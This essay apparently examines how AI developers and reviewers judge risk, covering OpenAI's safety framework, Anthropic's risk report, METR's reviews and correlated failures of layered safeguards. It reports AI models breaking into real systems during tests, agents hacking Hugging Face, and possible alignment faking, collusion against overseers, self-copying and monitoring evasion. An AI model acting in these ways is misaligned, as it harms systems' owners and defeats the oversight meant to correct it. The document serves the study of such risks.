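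A company can gain freedom by replacing a number with words, and OpenAI's safety framework is the clearest case. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 2023 draft suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this test and has not made its reasons public. Its 2025 framework refers instead to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations." An outsider could check the old test by timing hackers with and without the model, while the new wording leaves more to the company's judgment. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, and doubled productivity isn't the same as doubled harm.

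Commercial interests can also distort the inputs. Jackson and colleagues warn that reports from the security industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for its products. AI developers, by contrast, have an incentive to understate threats. Participants in the workshop liked the idea of an international body that would compare independent risk models, as the IPCC does for the climate, but they expected developers and governments to press it for reassuring estimates. They also thought an organization should not audit a developer that pays it for other services.

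In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose giving numerical risk estimates a formal role in deciding which AI models a developer may release. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues note that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, and they want the same for AI. But they admit that fixed guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings even their developers don't fully understand, so for now decisions would have to rely more on the estimates.

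Developers would then have a strong reason to choose methods that produce low estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, replacing human experts with simulated ones could reduce the estimated effect of AI more than tenfold without anyone falsifying a figure. A regulator that wanted to use such estimates would have to specify who makes them before seeing the results.

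## Qualitative judgments of layered AI safeguards

AI rules so far let developers assess risk in numbers or in words, and developers usually give their overall judgments in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has issued a series of such judgments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of them, and its reviews best show what verbal judgment can do.

### What the rules require

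The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a calculation. Touzet and colleagues note that it calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, which are roughly risks large enough to affect a whole society. The companies must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using methods that are at least "state of the art." The code doesn't specify which methods qualify, and it accepts estimates in numbers, in words such as "moderate," or in a mixture of the two.

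American states mostly require disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the laws of New York, California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

| Rule | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|
| EU code | Model and estimate systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
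| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |

The numbers in these texts mostly determine which companies must comply, how quickly they must report, how large a fine can be and how much damage counts as a catastrophe. None of the four texts appears to set a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be or what share of dangerous flaws oversight may miss.

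SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a risk was not "low." A claim that a monitoring system caught 90 percent of planted attacks would be much easier to disprove, because it could be checked against the test records. Auditors in Illinois will face a similar difficulty. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a developer could run them all and still leave the risk high, just as the FAA followed its own procedures after the first 737 MAX crash and did not prevent the second.

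### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A safety case for the model in the three-layer example might begin like this:

```
The model is safe enough to release to business customers
├─ It cannot break into a well-defended network
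│  └─ Evidence: results of hacking tests on the test copy
├─ Even if it could, safeguards would block harmful requests
│  └─ Evidence: hired attackers failed to get around them
└─ The test copy and the released version are the same
   └─ Evidence: a comparison of the two files
```

A reviewer can challenge any line of the safety case. The first two claims both rest on tests of the same copy, so neither has much support if the third claim is false, even though they look like separate defenses. A good safety case can therefore show a shared cause of failure without assigning it a probability. A poor one would leave out the third claim but look equally well organized.

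In November 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. Earlier that autumn it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Inspectors could time that response, but they would find it harder to check whether staff would recognize a danger in time to give the order, and a safety case may depend on both.

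Touzet and colleagues don't think safety cases can replace risk models. People write a safety case to support a claim, not to map all the ways harm could occur or estimate how likely and severe each would be. Touzet's group wants developers to build a risk model and use its results as evidence in the safety case.

### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a safety case. One part concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a fully informed person would find what goes on inside a model unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument step by step. Anthropic divides most of the risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

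risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then fills in the formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

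A qualitative judgment of layered safeguards has much the same structure as a probabilistic risk assessment, but its verbal ratings cannot be multiplied. If a reviewer calls misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, one reader might take these ratings to mean 10 percent and 60 percent, which leaves a 4 percent chance of unprevented harm. Another might take them to mean 0.1 percent and 90 percent, which leaves a 0.01 percent chance. Both readings are defensible, but the resulting risks differ by a factor of 400.

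Much of the argument also rests on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving traces. In its tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. An engineer using the NRC's method for reactor software would start by assuming that this claim was false, and then ask which safeguards were left.

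Mowshowitz also disputes the "somewhat likely" in the second row. Misalignment that is present in most situations and still unknown must already have escaped detection. Anthropic would then be badly wrong about its own models, and its safeguards would probably be based on the same mistaken beliefs. The formula still holds if its last factor accounts for this dependence, but "somewhat likely" then looks optimistic.

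### METR's review

On October 20, 2026, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to align the models.

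METR was much less satisfied with the evidence. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR endorsed the description of the risk as "low" but gave the layers of protection little credit for it.

The reasons for the rating matter more than the rating itself because they help readers judge how long it will hold. Limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, and the assessment was three months old when METR published its review. If METR had agreed with the rating because the safeguards were strong, its verdict might also have applied to the next model.

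If METR had written only "0.3 percent," a reader could not have told whether the figure was low because the models were weak or because the safeguards were strong. Two probabilities would have been more informative, one for the July models and one for more capable models behind the same safeguards. Their ratio would have indicated how much the safeguards needed to improve, though both figures would have been largely guesswork.

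Numerical estimates could also have shown how much METR's doubts about the methods mattered. Suppose the reviewers thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 if the methods worked, but saw a 20 percent chance that the methods had missed a risk of 1 in 100. The total would be 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 1 in 360, and more than two-thirds of it would come from the possible failure of the methods. If "not confident" instead meant a 2 percent chance of failure, that possibility would account for only about a sixth of the total. METR's wording is compatible with either reading, but better detection methods would be urgent only under the first.

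### What access to unpublished material changed

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight." That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the safeguard layers, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. On the criteria for the three oversight layers, METR had different staff from Anthropic but shared its evidence. METR relied on Anthropic's own account of that evidence, so a problem missing from the report would probably have escaped both organizations.

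METR has sometimes used its own evidence in reviews. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed only because its own tests had found that the model could not automate such work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

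In November METR got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The extra access gave METR better grounds for its judgment, but readers couldn't check whether they would have interpreted the material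 the same way.

Gathering material for an outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found another set of transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and that one of these contained a fourth case.

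The first search had therefore found three of the four known incidents. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but if Claude tends to overlook some kinds of misbehavior by Claude models, this search would have missed them too.

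### Techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai have tried to judge shared failures among AI safety techniques directly. They compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance.
- The AI's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The AI learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
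- Several AIs collude against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes the AI misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The AI behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

Their main table gives these results.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
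| AI feedback | Another AI rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter patterns inside the AI linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed AI explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
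| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 |

The overlaps between the techniques' weaknesses matter more than the totals. The first three techniques are among the cheapest to use, and a developer could easily combine them, but five of the seven conditions may make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is that good behavior in training may not carry over. By this analysis, two well-chosen layers could protect against more than three similar ones would. Dung and Mai caution that nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general AI.

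In the comparison of ten weak techniques with a single better one, a beta factor of only 0.1 would cancel the advantage of having ten. All ten would then fail together about 1 time in 100, as often as the better technique fails.

The marks are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they don't estimate how likely any of the conditions is, so a remote possibility counts as much as a probable one. They didn't always apply their criteria consistently. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its total from two to four. If two careful people can reach different marks within one paper, separate oversight bodies will surely disagree more. The paper also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and governance, so it can't be used to rate a review team or a government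 institute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends defense in depth because every current safeguard has weaknesses that other layers can make up for. Its 2025 edition, which Dung and Mai quote, concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs." This is a good reason to want several layers, provided they don't share weaknesses as widely as the cheap techniques in Dung and Mai's table.

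### What critics object to

Words such as "low" have no fixed meaning, as Anthropic's ratings illustrate. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in a later report. The rating was still "very low" although Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, and nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

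In August the rating rose to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic writes that its claims taken together would still imply a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. The change may therefore reflect greater risk, greater uncertainty, or both.

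A list of anticipated dangers can also be mistaken for a test of safeguards. Anthropic describes eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as an AI planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers, and argues that each is unlikely or that safeguards would catch it. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but not sufficient. A developer that has prepared for eight named dangers has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth, because it designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He points to a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the harm was a side effect of what the agents were doing, while Anthropic's list concentrates on intentional harm.

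Readers can make the same mistake with lists of layers. Anthropic's staff, Claude and METR all reviewed the company's August argument, but all three depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had collected, so it would be a serious error to count them as three independent checks. Claude's review did raise a sensible concern, that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests.

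Outsiders also can't tell whether oversight is improving. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls developers' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra had unusually good access, having worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of verbal judgment can answer that a number would have been just as hard to check. If Anthropic had written "0.1 percent" instead of "very low," no record of past catastrophes could have shown it to be wrong. The words at least didn't imply a measurement. Anthropic also changed the rating in response to events and gave its reasons, which allowed METR and Mowshowitz to attack particular steps in its reasoning.

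Cotra proposes that outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Developers could then copy one another's precautions in detail, and the public could judge which evaluators were competent. Readers could not judge the work of an evaluator who published only a verdict, whether "low" or "0.1 percent." She accepts that full openness is impossible. For example, METR withheld its prompts and code in the Hugging Face investigation. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) took the modest step of listing public and unpublished evidence separately.

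The reply is a convincing defense against demands for a single probability of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to avoid numbers for individual layers. Anthropic already evaluates the automated systems that monitor its models' work. Testing each new version on the same set of planted misbehavior would show outsiders whether detection was improving, without anyone first having to turn "low" into a percentage.

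Verbal thresholds are also easy to revise. Anthropic changed two of its risk thresholds in the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks the new one for biological weapons is narrower because it covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He expects developers in general to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Developers can also change numerical thresholds, as OpenAI did when it dropped its test of doubled productivity, but the removal of a number is easy to see.

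### Fixed guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues propose a mixed system in which fixed guarantees would rule out the events that society considers unacceptable, and probability estimates would cover the wider range of risks. Developers would update their estimates as tests and incidents provided new evidence, and policymakers would decide how much risk to tolerate.

The fixed guarantees are difficult to provide because developers have no complete plan of an AI model's internal logic, since they produce the model by adjusting an enormous number of values until it fits its training data. Touzet's group therefore wants more research on AI with provably safe components. Until that research succeeds, a promise that a model will never help with a cyberattack is not a guarantee in the engineering sense.

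Some fixed rules concern a model's surroundings instead, and these can be used now. A law could forbid release until the government institute had tested the final version. OpenAI no longer allows live internet access during its most advanced training runs. An inspector can check compliance with either rule without understanding how the model works internally.

Even simple rules of this kind can fail, though. In all four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. The same outside partner had built the tests. A regulator that relied on such a barrier would want to know how often errors like this occur, and developers could count them.
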